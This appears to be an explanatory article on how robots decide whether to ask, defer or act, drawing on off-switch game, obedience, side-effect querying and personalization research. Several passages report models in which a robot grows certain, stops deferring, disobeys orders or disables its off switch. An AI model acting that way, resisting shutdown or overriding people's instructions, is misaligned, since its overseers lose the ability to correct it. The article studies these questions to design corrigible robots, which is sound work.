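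A question is worth nothing if the answer cannot change what Robbie does. When the kitchen has only one kind of coffee, Robbie gains nothing by asking which blend Harriet prefers. A question is also worth less if the answer may be wrong. Suppose Harriet is on the phone and gives the right answer only 80 percent of the time. Following her answer yields 8.4 on average, so the question is worth 0.8 instead of 2.4. If she were right only 70 percent of the time, her answer would be no more reliable than Robbie's own guess, and the question would be worth nothing.

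### The off switch as a question

As Vardi feared, a robot whose only goal is coffee has a reason to protect its off switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed that this changes if the robot wants what the person wants and is unsure what that is. In their model, a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

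In an example from Russell, Robbie is considering booking Harriet an expensive hotel. Robbie believes that the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount between −40 and +60 to her, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. Switching itself off is worth 0. If Robbie waits, there is a 40 percent chance that Harriet dislikes the hotel and switches Robbie off, for a value of 0, and a 60 percent chance that she approves, for an average value of 30. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking at once.

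To state this generally, let *u* be what the action is worth to Harriet and P(*u*) the probability density that Robbie gives to each value. Then

E(act) = ∫ *u* P(*u*) d*u*, over all values of *u*

E(wait) = ∫ *u* P(*u*) d*u*, over positive values of *u* only

Negative values drop out of the second integral because Harriet would stop the action. The difference is

E(wait) − E(act) = ∫ (−*u*) P(*u*) d*u*, over negative values of *u*

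This difference can't be below zero, so waiting is never worse than acting if Harriet decides well and waiting itself causes no loss. Waiting is also never worse than Robbie switching itself off, because E(wait) includes only positive values. If the action could turn out either good or bad, waiting is strictly better than both. For the hotel, the difference is the 40 percent chance of a bad booking times its average loss of 20, which is 8. The value of asking about coffee had the same form, a 30 percent chance of a mistake times its loss of 8.

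Waiting helps only because Harriet's decision depends on what the hotel is worth to her. If lightning switched Robbie off half the time, regardless of the hotel's value to her, waiting would be worth 5, and Robbie would do better to book at once. Robbie therefore has a reason to protect itself from lightning but no reason to stop Harriet from switching it off.

### Interruptions and mistakes

Russell makes two changes to this model. The first is that interrupting Harriet lowers her payoff. If it does so by more than 8, Robbie should book the hotel without asking. The surer Robbie is, the smaller the loss that will stop it from asking. Russell adds that if Harriet is very grumpy about interruptions, she should not be surprised if Robbie occasionally does things she dislikes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean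 Utilities*, proved that if asking causes any such loss, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. They advise people who want to keep control not to penalise a robot for asking.

The second change is to suppose that Harriet makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whatever is at stake. Waiting is then worth 18 × (1 − *e*) − 8 × *e*, or 18 − 26*e*, because she sometimes blocks a good hotel and sometimes approves a bad one. Even if asking her is no trouble, Robbie should wait only if she errs less than about 31 percent of the time.

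Waiting is more attractive if Harriet is noisily rational. Suppose she approves a booking with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*u*/10)), where *e* is now the mathematical constant. She would choose wrongly about 14 percent of the time, but waiting would still be worth about 16.5, because most of her mistakes would be about hotels she neither liked nor disliked much. If she made mistakes at the same rate regardless of the stakes, waiting would be worth about 14.4.

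Russell uses the example of a self-driving car carrying a toddler, as do Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler's decisions are almost no evidence of whether the car is driving badly, so the car should not let the toddler switch it off on the freeway.

Making a robot as unsure as possible, so that it always defers, can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran simulations in which a robot got a noisy hint of what the person wanted. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the hint justified. With more uncertainty than that, it deferred more readily but was less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Robbie would have the same problem if it ignored years of coffee orders and asked Harriet every morning what she drank.

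Harriet can also lack information that Robbie has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) shows that waiting may then be worse than acting, even if she is perfectly rational and asking takes no time or effort. In one example, an assistant has code to delete some files. Only the person knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code works with. All four combinations are equally likely.

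| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks whether to run the code without saying whether the code is old or new, the person's best choice is to approve on the new version and refuse on the old one, which gives an average of 1. If the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average is 1.75. If it could tell her which code it had, she could always choose correctly, and the average would be 2. This is another reason for Robbie to mention the $22 price when it asks Harriet whether to buy the coffee.

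Telling her everything may not be possible, and partial remedies can backfire. Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, made it best for the assistant to defer less.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model lets the robot learn what the person wants only from her decision about the switch. If the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

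### Which side effects to ask about

Robbie may also not know whether it is allowed to walk on a rug, move a box or open a closed door on its way to the coffee. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) worked out which of these a robot should ask about.

Their robot sorts the features of its surroundings into three groups. It knows that it may change the *free* features, such as its own position, and must not change the *locked* ones, such as a priceless vase. It does not know whether it may change the *unknown* features, so it treats them as locked until the person says otherwise. This is a strict version of leaving everything else as it was, except that the robot can ask for permission.

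In one example, a robot has to reach a switch, which could just as well be a coffee pot. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. The robot could instead open a door and either move one of two boxes or walk around all the boxes. There is another box and another closed door elsewhere.

The robot first plans as if it could change any unknown feature, and finds the route across the carpet. It adds the carpet to a list and plans again with the carpet locked, which gives a route that moves the first box and opens a door. It adds that box and door to the list and keeps planning with different combinations locked until no new features appear. The final list has the carpet, two boxes and one door. The robot doesn't need to ask about the other box and the other door, because no answer would lead it to use them.

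The person may not want to answer even four questions, so Zhang and colleagues also look for the best few to ask. The robot has no probabilities for her answers and can't calculate the expected value of asking, so it looks for the questions with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the most it could lose by asking them instead of others.

Suppose, for illustration, that the routes take these times:

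| Route | What it changes | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | carpet | 2 |
| Past the first box | first box, door | 4 |
| Past the second box | second box, door | 5 |
| Around the boxes | door | 7 |
| The long way round | nothing | 12 |

If the robot can ask about only two features, it should choose the carpet and the door. In the worst case, the person forbids the carpet but would have allowed both the first box and the door, and the robot loses three minutes by taking seven instead of four. If it asks about the first box and the door, the worst case is that she forbids both but would have allowed the carpet, and it takes twelve minutes instead of two. If it asks about the carpet and the first box, it could lose eight minutes, because moving the box helps only if the robot can also open the door.

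Zhang and colleagues tested their method in 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each. Its questions were always as good as those from an exhaustive search, which became much slower as the number of questions grew. A simpler method that adds questions one at a time often did as well when the robot could ask about only one or two features, but did worse when it could ask about more.

The simpler method also led to poor questions when the robot could close a door behind it. With that method, the robot asked whether it could open the door and whether it could leave the door open. With Zhang and colleagues' method, it asked about the door and the carpet, since closing the door takes only one more step.

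A poor choice of questions cannot lead this robot to do something forbidden, because it treats anything it has not asked about as locked. This holds only if the robot knows what its actions will change and the person knows what she minds. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, deals with cases where the robot has no permitted route at the start. The robot then tries to find a permitted route, or prove that none exists, with the fewest questions on average. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) covers robots that do not know about a side effect at all, such as one that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. Such a robot cannot think to ask about the rug, so it has to learn from a person's feedback, or somebody has to change its surroundings.

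### Following orders or inferring what she wants

Robbie could also avoid deciding when to ask by always following Harriet's orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares this with inferring what she wants and acting on that. In the paper's model, a person repeatedly gives a robot orders, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The robot knows the features of each option but not how much weight the person gives them, which it learns about from the orders.

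"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that if the person always orders what is best for her, the best possible robot always obeys. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that correctly infers her preferences does better than an obedient one, but only because it sometimes disobeys. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

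Suppose Robbie is 95 percent sure that Harriet wants coffee, and she names the wrong drink one time in ten. If she says "tea", the probability that she wants coffee is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 68 percent. With the earlier utilities, bringing tea has an expected utility of about 4.6, and bringing coffee about 7.4. A reliable answer to "Did you mean tea?" would add about 2.6 to the expected utility of bringing coffee without asking. Milli and colleagues' robot cannot ask this, so their comparison leaves out asking, which is often the best choice.

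The case for disobedience also assumes that the robot's model of the person is right. Suppose Robbie thinks that Harriet cares only about price and speed. Instant coffee is cheap and quick, a latte is expensive and slow, and decaf is exactly halfway between them on both. However Robbie weighs price against speed, decaf is never better than both of the others. If Harriet orders decaf because she wants to sleep, Robbie will treat every such order as a mistake.

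In simulations, robots that lacked a relevant feature obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the always-obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

They also recommend a simpler learning method than the theoretically best one, in which the robot ignores its prior and finds the weights that make the person's orders most likely. It then follows her first order if any weights could make that order the best choice, and it behaves the same way even if it misjudges how often she errs.

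The robot can check whether its model is missing features. It obeys all of its first ten orders, then calculates how often it would have obeyed each one had that order come first. If it would not almost always have obeyed, its model is probably missing features, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this check improved the performance of robots with missing features and did not hurt those with the right ones. The simulated people made random errors of the kind the robot expected, so the results do not show how well the check works with real people. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

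### Preferences the robot has not considered

The decaf example is part of a larger problem with relying on uncertainty. Russell concludes that Robbie will stop deferring to Harriet as it learns more about her. This is harmless if Robbie's prior gave some probability to her true preferences, because Robbie ends up doing what she would have done in its place. But if the prior left them out, Robbie can become certain of something false about what she wants.

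Russell illustrates this with the paperclip game, where Harriet values a paperclip at 12 cents. If Robbie is sure from the start that the value lies between 25 and 75 cents, it will eventually become certain that the value is 25 cents, the closest it considers possible. It will then stop asking permission and stop letting her switch it off. Russell notes that this hardly matters for paperclips but could matter a great deal if Robbie were weighing the quality of a seriously ill person's life against its length.

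The same thing can happen with coffee. Suppose Harriet wants coffee in the morning and tea at night, but Robbie considers only two possibilities. Either she always wants coffee and picks tea by mistake one time in ten, or she always wants tea and picks coffee by mistake just as often. Robbie starts out thinking the two are equally likely, then sees her choose coffee six times and tea three times. Each coffee multiplies the odds that she always wants coffee by nine and each tea divides them by nine, so the odds are now 729 to 1. By the earlier rule, asking is worth about 0.01. Robbie therefore stops asking and brings her coffee every night, and it will become more confident if she keeps choosing coffee more often than tea.

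In Russell's other example, Robbie looks after the climate. Robbie considers that Harriet might care about sea level, temperature, rainfall, hurricanes and several other things, but the colour of the sky is not on its list. If turning the sky orange would slightly improve the other results, Robbie will do it without hesitation.

Russell's solution is for Robbie to give some probability to every logically possible preference, including that Harriet would pay to get rid of staples because she once stapled her finger to a table. Robbie should also allow for an unlimited number of attributes that it does not know about. If it cannot explain her choices with the attributes it knows, it should infer that something else matters to her and try to find out what. Robbie could do this with the drinks, since three mistakes in nine are more than it should expect from someone who errs one time in ten.

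Russell said in 2019 that he knew of no working robots of this kind, though the general idea fits current thinking about machine learning. Milli and colleagues' check is a partial solution, since it can show that a feature is missing but not which one.

Another difficulty, which better engineering may not remove, is that Harriet's choices can reveal an unknown attribute only if they involve it. She has never had to choose between a blue sky and an orange one, so nothing she has done would look odd to a robot that had not thought of the sky's colour. It would not find out that she minded until it had changed the colour.

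Giving everything a small probability also makes it harder to decide what to ask. If Robbie thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that some change would lose Harriet 10,000 points, a reliable answer about it could be worth up to 10 points, as much as the right drink. Robbie could imagine thousands of such possibilities on every errand. It would have to ask about all of them unless it had good reasons to think most were far less likely, and calculating the value of information does not provide those reasons.

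### When Harriet does not know yet

Sometimes Harriet can't answer a question about her preferences because she has to try something to know whether she likes it. Suppose her usual drink is worth 6 to her, and a new one has a 30 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 70 percent chance of being worth 2. The new drink has an expected value of 4.4, so she gives up 1.6 on average by trying it. If she likes it, she gains 4 every time she orders it afterwards. Because the chance of that is 30 percent, the expected gain is 1.2 per later visit, and trying the drink is worthwhile if she will come back at least twice.

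*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot could help in such cases. In a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem named after slot machines, someone repeatedly chooses between options without knowing how good each one is on average. In the paper's version, the person asks for an option, the robot provides either that one or another, and she finds out how good it was. The robot sees only what she asks for.

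If Harriet already knew her favourite drink and asked for it most often, Robbie could bring whatever she had requested most. Chan and colleagues prove that this strategy can fail permanently when she is still learning what she likes. Suppose her first cup of a new blend is badly made. She goes back to her usual drink, Robbie brings it because she keeps asking for it, and neither of them discovers that she would have preferred the new blend.

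Robbie does better by occasionally bringing each drink, less often over time, and otherwise bringing the one she has requested most. If she most often asks for the drink that has been best so far, the share of poor choices eventually falls to zero. In simulations, the robots tended to try things out first, then watch what the person asked for, then settle on the best option.

Chan and colleagues also found that people who learn well on their own are not always the easiest to help. Suppose every cup is either good or bad, and Harriet asks for the same drink again after a good cup and switches at random after a bad one. On her own, she would never settle on the best drink. But a robot that knows her habit can tell from each request whether the last cup was good, so it can do as well as the best possible learner who tastes the drinks herself.

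The model includes no penalty for bringing Harriet something she did not order. A real customer would probably mind, so Robbie would usually do better to suggest the new blend and let the customer decide.

### When neither drink is better

Harriet may also know all about two drinks and still be unable to say which she prefers. Benavoli and colleagues argue that robots have to allow for such *incomplete preferences*. People often care about several things at once, and an option can be better in one way and worse in another.

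Suppose coffee scores 9 for taste and 2 for how well Harriet sleeps afterwards, and herbal tea scores 4 for taste and 8 for sleep. She will choose coffee if she gives taste more than about 55 percent of the weight, and tea otherwise. If that weight varies from one evening to the next, her choice may change too. A robot that assumes she has a single fixed ranking will then treat some of her choices as mistakes, even though her scores for taste and sleep never change.

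In Benavoli and colleagues' model, a robot that does not represent its uncertainty about a person's preferences never defers to that person if they are error-prone. They checked this by simulating 1,000 decisions. A robot that used a single best estimate of the preferences never deferred, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did. They therefore want people to be able to answer that neither option is better, and robots to learn several utilities instead of one. They note that developers of language models usually make people choose between two answers when collecting preference data.

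Their results support this advice less strongly than the paper's title suggests. Forced choices weaken a robot's reason to defer but do not always remove it, since a robot that keeps track of its uncertainty may still defer to someone who seems error-prone. Allowing "neither" can also leave Robbie with no best action, though with drinks Robbie can bring either one if Harriet has no preference.

A robot's own preferences could be incomplete too. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for a robot that has no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. Such a robot could let people switch it off even if it were certain about its objective.

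Benavoli and colleagues suggest that an instruction to shut down should outrank every task, so that no amount of useful work could justify ignoring it. They would also put "do not kill" at the top, but acknowledge that such rankings are much harder to apply when a rule is vaguer or its results are uncertain. A robot that followed "do not kill" strictly might refuse to drive to fetch coffee, because every drive carries some risk of killing someone.

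## Robots that fill gaps from general knowledge and past requests

Harriet has fewer questions to answer if Robbie can work out what she wants from other sources. One is general knowledge of what people usually mean by "coffee", which language models learn from their training text. Another is a record of Harriet's past requests. Roboticists have tested both, mostly on errands other than fetching coffee.

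### Usefulness times the chance of success

A language model can suggest steps for almost any errand, but many of them will be useless to a particular robot. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who has spilled a drink and asks for help. A language model might suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if there isn't one in the room.

SayCan was an early attempt by Google researchers to fill gaps in requests using general knowledge. It chose from a fixed list of short skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can. For each skill, a language model estimated how likely that skill was to be the right next step, and a second program estimated the robot's chance of completing it from its current position. SayCan multiplied the two estimates, carried out the skill with the highest product and repeated the process until "done" scored highest.

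Suppose Harriet asks for coffee and there is none in view. The language model might score "pick up the coffee" at 0.5 and "find the coffee" at 0.3. But the robot has only a 0.05 chance of picking up something it can't see, and a 0.9 chance of finding it. Multiplying the two numbers for each action gives 0.025 and 0.27, so the robot looks for the coffee first.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, first in a mock office kitchen where the robot had practised its skills and then in a real one. Three people judged whether each attempt succeeded, by majority vote. In the mock kitchen, the robot chose the right steps for 84 percent of the instructions and carried out 74 percent successfully. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81 and 60 percent. When the researchers removed the estimate of the robot's chance of success, the robot chose the right steps 67 percent of the time.

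Fifteen of the instructions, like Harriet's, named a general kind of thing, for example "Bring me a fruit". These were among the hardest. The robot carried out 47 percent of them in the mock kitchen and 40 percent in the real one. It also had trouble with requests for drinks with caffeine, and for a snack that wasn't an apple. It did better when the request mentioned a purpose it could use. When someone who had just exercised wanted a drink and a snack, it brought water and an apple.

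Language models have improved greatly since 2022, so these failures are weak evidence of what a robot could understand now. SayCan's way of choosing is more relevant today, because neither number it used depended on who was asking. The judges also assessed only whether a plan met the instruction, not whether the fruit suited the person who wanted it.

Multiplying the two numbers also treats bringing the wrong drink as no worse than bringing nothing. Suppose Harriet asks for something to keep her awake. The language model gives a probability of 0.6 that she wants coffee and 0.25 that she wants cola, and the robot has a 0.3 chance of succeeding with the coffee pot and a 0.9 chance with the can. The products are 0.18 for coffee and 0.225 for cola, so the robot brings cola. But if a drink is worth 10 to Harriet when she wants it and −5 when she doesn't, and a failed attempt is worth 0, trying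 for coffee has an expected value of 0.3 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5) = 1.2, while trying for cola has an expected value of 0.9 × (0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 5), or about −1.1.

### A few examples turned into a rule

In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) describe a robot that picks objects up off the floor and puts them away. General knowledge is not much help with this task, because people keep their things in very different places. The robot's owner types in a few examples, such as yellow shirts and white socks going in the drawer, and black and dark purple shirts in the closet. A language model then sums these up as a rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured ones in the closet. The robot uses the rule for clothes that weren't in the examples.

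The first test of this used written descriptions of 96 made-up households. Each household had two to five places to put things, with two examples and two new objects for each place.

| What the language model had to go on | New objects it put in the right place |
|---|---|
| Common sense only | 45.6% |
| The examples | 78.5% |
| The examples and its own summary of them | 91.2% |
| A summary written by a person | 97.5% |

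Random guessing would have scored roughly 30 percent, so common sense helped only a little. But the researchers deliberately made the test households sort things in many different ways, such as by material or season, so the low score doesn't show how often common sense would fail in ordinary homes.

Wu and colleagues also asked 40 people from their own institutions to compare the rule-based placements with those of the best alternative method that didn't use a summary. Across 960 comparisons, people preferred the rule-based placements 47 percent of the time and the alternative 19 percent of the time, and had no preference in the rest. They judged which placements fitted somebody else's stated preferences, so the study did not test whether the method could learn their own.

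A real robot tidied eight arrangements of ten objects, three times each, and put away 85 percent of the objects correctly. The failures came from failing to spot, misidentifying or fumbling an object, not from the rules.

A rule for coffee could be too narrow or too broad. The most common fault in TidyBot's summaries was that they just listed the examples. If Harriet had a flat white on Monday and a cappuccino on Tuesday, the rule "flat white or cappuccino" would not help Robbie in a kitchen that has only filter coffee and a jug of milk, but "coffee with milk" would. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) describes a program that interviews people and then writes rules for a kitchen robot. The program's instructions give "Always serve drinks cold, never hot" as an example of a good rule. Someone might well agree to that while thinking about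 juice, and then be given cold coffee. But Harriet can read a written rule and correct it.

### What people do for themselves

Some requests don't even specify which task the person wants done. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) handles requests like "help me with the laundry" by comparing what a person does alone with what they ask the robot to do. A model that can interpret images rates each task on 15 demands, such as lifting, bending and memory. A simple statistical model then learns which demands tend to lead to a request for help.

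When a vague request comes in, the system lists possible tasks. It gives each task two scores, one for how well it fits what the person has been doing lately and one for how likely they are to want help with it, and multiplies them. Suppose Harriet gets her own mugs but always asks Robbie to carry water, and now says "help me with the coffee". Filling the water tank might score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and fetching a mug 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The robot suggests the tasks with the highest scores, and the person chooses.

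The researchers tried this in three laundry scenarios, with ten trials of each. The system first received videos of a person doing household jobs, along with eight clear requests for help. The requests all involved reaching up high in one scenario, bending down in another, and lifting something heavy in the third. Then the person opened the washing machine and said "help me with the laundry".

In 29 of 30 trials, at least one of the robot's top two suggestions matched the earlier requests and helped get the machine started. The robot most often offered to take a piece of clothing down from the dryer in the first scenario, pick up a sock in the second and fetch the detergent in the third. When Aliasghari and Nejat removed the score for what the person wanted help with, neither of the top two suggestions matched the earlier requests in seven of the ten reaching trials and six of the ten lifting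 trials.

The system took about a minute to make its suggestions, and most people could have started the machine themselves in that time. With less reasoning, it took 20 to 24 seconds but succeeded in only 25 of the 30 trials.

They also put the system on a real robot at a university reception desk, but members of the research group played the receptionist, the students and the instructor. They have not yet run a user study. The method also assumes that people ask for help because a task is demanding. Harriet might usually get her own coffee because she likes talking to people at the machine, and ask Robbie only when she has a deadline. The ratings would not reflect either reason.

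### Coffee for two people

In *Relevance for Human Robot Collaboration*, Zhang, Huang and Youcef-Toumi (2024) demonstrated a robot that served coffee. They fixed a robot arm to a conference snack table, added a camera and a microphone, and gave the robot the recorded preferences of only one of two guests.

The first guest took a coffee, and the robot handed them whole milk and a stirrer without asking. The second guest gave no sign of wanting anything, so the robot waited. When the two began talking about coffee, it served the second guest a coffee, asked how they took it and then brought the rest. Serving the coffee first made sense because the guest's answer about milk would not have changed that step.

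The robot chooses what to offer by estimating how likely each kind of item on the table is to be relevant, and then how likely each item of that kind is. If the probability that the guest wants an addition to their coffee is 0.8, and the probability of whole milk given that they want an addition is 0.5, whole milk scores 0.4. The robot considers anything above 0.2. These probabilities come from the guest's record if there is one, and otherwise from a language model. If they are too uncertain, the robot waits or asks.

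In a simulation of the coffee table, this method asked about 7 questions, compared with about 37 for a robot that asks about every object in sight. That baseline makes the improvement look larger than it is. Seven questions would still be a lot for one cup of coffee, especially as they include separate ones about plastic and paper cups.

A demonstration with two guests shows that a robot can combine a record, a default and a question in one errand, but not how often the robot would succeed. A single run in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) doesn't show a success rate either. In that run, a robot sent for water found none, asked which drink to bring instead and delivered orange juice.

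### When the usual answer does not fit

Robbie needs some way to decide how much to trust its record of Harriet over what people usually want. One standard method is to count the general default as if it were a number of past orders. Let *m* be the share of people who take milk, and suppose Harriet has taken it *k* times out of *n*. The probability that she wants it today is then

(*Nm* + *k*) / (*N* + *n*)

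where *N* is the number of imaginary orders that the default counts for. Suppose 60 percent of people take milk, and Harriet has ordered three coffees, all black. If *N* is 10, the probability that she wants milk is 6/13, or about 46 percent. If *N* is 1, it is 0.6/4, or 15 percent. *N* should be small if people differ from one another but each nearly always has the same thing. It should be large if everyone varies from day to day in much the same way.

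Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, found a similar difference in where people keep things. They asked 200 people where they kept 15 household objects and how fixed those places were, and gave them a short personality questionnaire. The researchers used the answers to simulate households, then compared a program that guessed from personality with one that always chose the most common place. For objects with a fixed place, such as toothbrushes and pillows, both were right about 78 percent of the time. For phones, water bottles and notebooks, guessing from personality was right 61 percent of the time, and choosing the most common place was right 48 percent of the time.

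The participants themselves, however, usually preferred the average guess to the personal one, even for movable objects such as phones and notebooks. In blind comparisons, excluding ties, they chose the personal guess 28 percent of the time for fixed objects and 36 percent for movable ones. A personality questionnaire is probably a much poorer guide than a record of what someone has done, but the result shows that weak personal evidence can be worse than none.

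Defaults based on what most people want are a bigger problem for people with unusual needs. Suppose one person in an office of twenty drinks only decaf. A robot that brings everybody ordinary coffee is right 95 percent of the time, but it is wrong for the same person every day. If the robot keeps a record, it can learn from her complaints, but she has to complain first. If milk makes someone ill, even one mistake is harmful.

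*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that user profiles help a robot choose correctly. The robot packed items such as a cap, an umbrella or a towel for activities like going for a run. It had profiles of two users, some of whose habits were unusual. It made the right choice 16 times out of 16 with the profiles and 16 times out of 20 with common sense alone. The researchers invented the profiles and counted individual choices, so these figures don't show how many real people a robot using only common sense would choose wrongly for.

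A language model's defaults may not match the local average. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) compared six language models with people in the United States. When standardising a list of dates, 70 percent of the people put the month first, but three of the models more often put the day first. When correcting the grammar of a note containing Pittsburgh dialect words, people kept those words 76 percent of the time, while two of the models never did. Newer models may behave differently. The researchers also worried that culture could become more uniform if models tend to do everyday tasks in only a few ways. Robots that all relied on the same model's idea of a normal coffee could have that effect too.

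### Habits that change

A record can also go out of date. In an example from *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), a user asks for their favourite drink and the agent picks herbal tea, the favourite in its record. The user has to explain that they now prefer coffee. Robots can miss a change even when people announce it. When the CarryOn robot made sandwiches from remembered preferences, it got all 24 steps right, but after the user changed their diet and told the robot, it got 20 out of 24 right.

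People often don't announce changes in their routines, especially temporary ones. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) simulates households in which one resident falls ill, recovers and later falls ill again. During the illness, the resident's things turn up in different rooms, and a robot has to find them without knowing that anyone is sick.

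A simple rule, to look first in the room where the robot had last seen the object, was right on the first try 82 percent of the time. Two programs that used a language model to keep written summaries were right 77 and 76 percent of the time. A language model given the full list of past sightings was right 85 percent of the time, and adding summaries brought no measurable improvement.

The difference was clearest when the illness came back. The simple rule's accuracy for objects that had changed rooms fell by 59 percentage points on the first day of the first illness, but by only 31 on the first day of the second. For one of the programs with summaries, accuracy fell by 51 and 48 points, so it had kept almost nothing useful from the first illness. This part of the study covered only three households, so the sizes of these drops are uncertain.

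The summaries recorded where things went but not why. Of the 426 notes that listed an object in the room where it was moved during the illness, none mentioned that anyone was sick. Many gave a time of day instead. If Harriet drinks ginger tea for a week because she has a cold, Robbie might note that she likes ginger tea in the afternoon and keep bringing it after she has recovered. Telling the program the reason helped only briefly, because in seven runs out of eight it later deleted the reason from its notes.

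Summaries did make TidyBot's language model much more accurate, but TidyBot had to place objects it had no examples of, and a rule is useful for that. Wang and Srivastava's robot did better with the original sightings because it was looking for the same objects again. Robbie will face both situations, so it could keep Harriet's past orders as well as any rule drawn from them. The sightings took up less than 75 kilobytes a day, so storage is not an obstacle.

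### Whose record it is

In a shared home, Robbie also has to know who is speaking, because "my cup" means a different cup for each person. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) includes this kind of ownership among the things a household robot has to remember. When CarryOn had profiles of two users and one of them asked it to pack, it got 16 of 18 choices right, compared with 16 of 16 when it had a single profile.

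*Coffee With a Hint of Data* (Irfan, Hellou and Belpaeme, 2021) includes this kind of mistake in a set of simulated conversations with a robot barista. The barista suggests a regular customer's most common order, or the latest one if there is a tie, but in some conversations it mistakes one customer for another or remembers the wrong order. The researchers trained several dialogue programs on these conversations and found none good enough to use in a real shop, partly because the programs could not learn new customers' names and orders. They point out that looking up orders in an ordinary database is easy by comparison. Current language models would probably do much better, but a robot that misidentifies a customer will still look up the wrong order.

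The barista's habit of suggesting an order before making it limits the damage, since a customer can say that it isn't theirs, but it doesn't protect the other customer's privacy. *Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems* (2026) warns that robots in shared homes need to keep each person's preferences and data private from the others. This can be hard even when the robot has identified the right person. If Harriet has privately told Robbie that she is pregnant, and Robbie switches her to decaf in front of her colleagues, some may guess why.

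People's wants also sometimes conflict, as when two people want the last cup of coffee. A household can settle this with its own rule, and some evidence suggests that current models can follow such a rule even when it goes against custom. *LUDIUS* (2026), a set of tests for household robots, reversed the house rules in 11 episodes, for instance by having children served before their elders. The models followed the rule they were given in some of these episodes, including ones about whom to serve first.

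## Robots that ask before acting

A robot barista that suggests a customer's usual order is asking a question, even if it asks the same one every time. Other robots decide when to ask and what to ask about. Roboticists have tested these in simulations, on physical hardware and with people.

### Handing it over or asking first

An early example is *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback* (2017), in which Whitney, Rosen and colleagues at Brown University gave a robot three choices when someone requested an object. It could hand over an item, wait for more information, or hold its gripper over an item and ask "this one?" The robot estimated the probability that the person wanted each item on the table, and updated these estimates from the person's words, the direction of their pointing arm, and their answers to its questions.

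The robot chose its actions using a point system. It gained 10 points for handing over the right item and lost 12.5 for a wrong one, 6 for asking and 1 for waiting. Suppose it is choosing between two markers and the likelier one has probability *p*. Handing that one over has an expected value of 10*p* − 12.5(1 − *p*). Asking about it first and getting a truthful answer leads to the right marker and earns 10 − 6 = 4 points. Ignoring the option of waiting, the robot should ask if *p* is below about 73 percent. This applies the earlier rule for when a question is worth asking. Whitney and colleagues based the point values on how many seconds each action takes, then adjusted them in trials. The values reflect time and accuracy, not how much people dislike questions.

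The robot also used a "no" to narrow down what the person wanted. If somebody asked for a marker and said no to one of the two on the table, the robot could hand over the other without asking again.

Sixteen people each asked a robot 54 times for one of six items: two identical bowls, two identical markers and two identical spoons. For half of them, the items were far apart and easy to point at. For the other half, the items were 15 centimetres apart and the person stood more than three metres away. Each person used three versions of the robot. The first never asked questions, the second always asked at least one and continued until it was 95 percent sure, and the third decided for itself whether to ask.

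With the items close together, the robot that decided for itself whether to ask was 11.1 percent more accurate than the one that never asked, and took only about half a second longer. Across both layouts, it was 2.17 seconds, or 25 percent, faster than the robot that always asked, and slightly more accurate. The accuracy result surprised the researchers, who had expected more questions to mean fewer mistakes. The speech recognition sometimes heard "yes" as "hand", so every extra question was another chance to mishear. The robot that never asked was occasionally unsure and could only wait, while the person had no idea that it needed more information.

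Speech recognition has improved a lot since then, but the same thing could happen with a distracted person. If Harriet is on the phone and Robbie asks her four questions about her coffee, she has four chances to give a wrong answer.

### Lettered options and a cut-off

The Brown robot had a complete list of the items anyone could want. For a request like "fetch some coffee", a robot first has to generate the possible meanings. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that uses a language model to do this.

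The model receives a written description of the scene, the request and a few worked examples from other scenes. It proposes four different next steps, labelled A to D, and KnowNo adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and KnowNo records the probability it gives each letter. Ren and colleagues use letters because language models tend to give long sentences lower probabilities than short ones, which would distort the scores.

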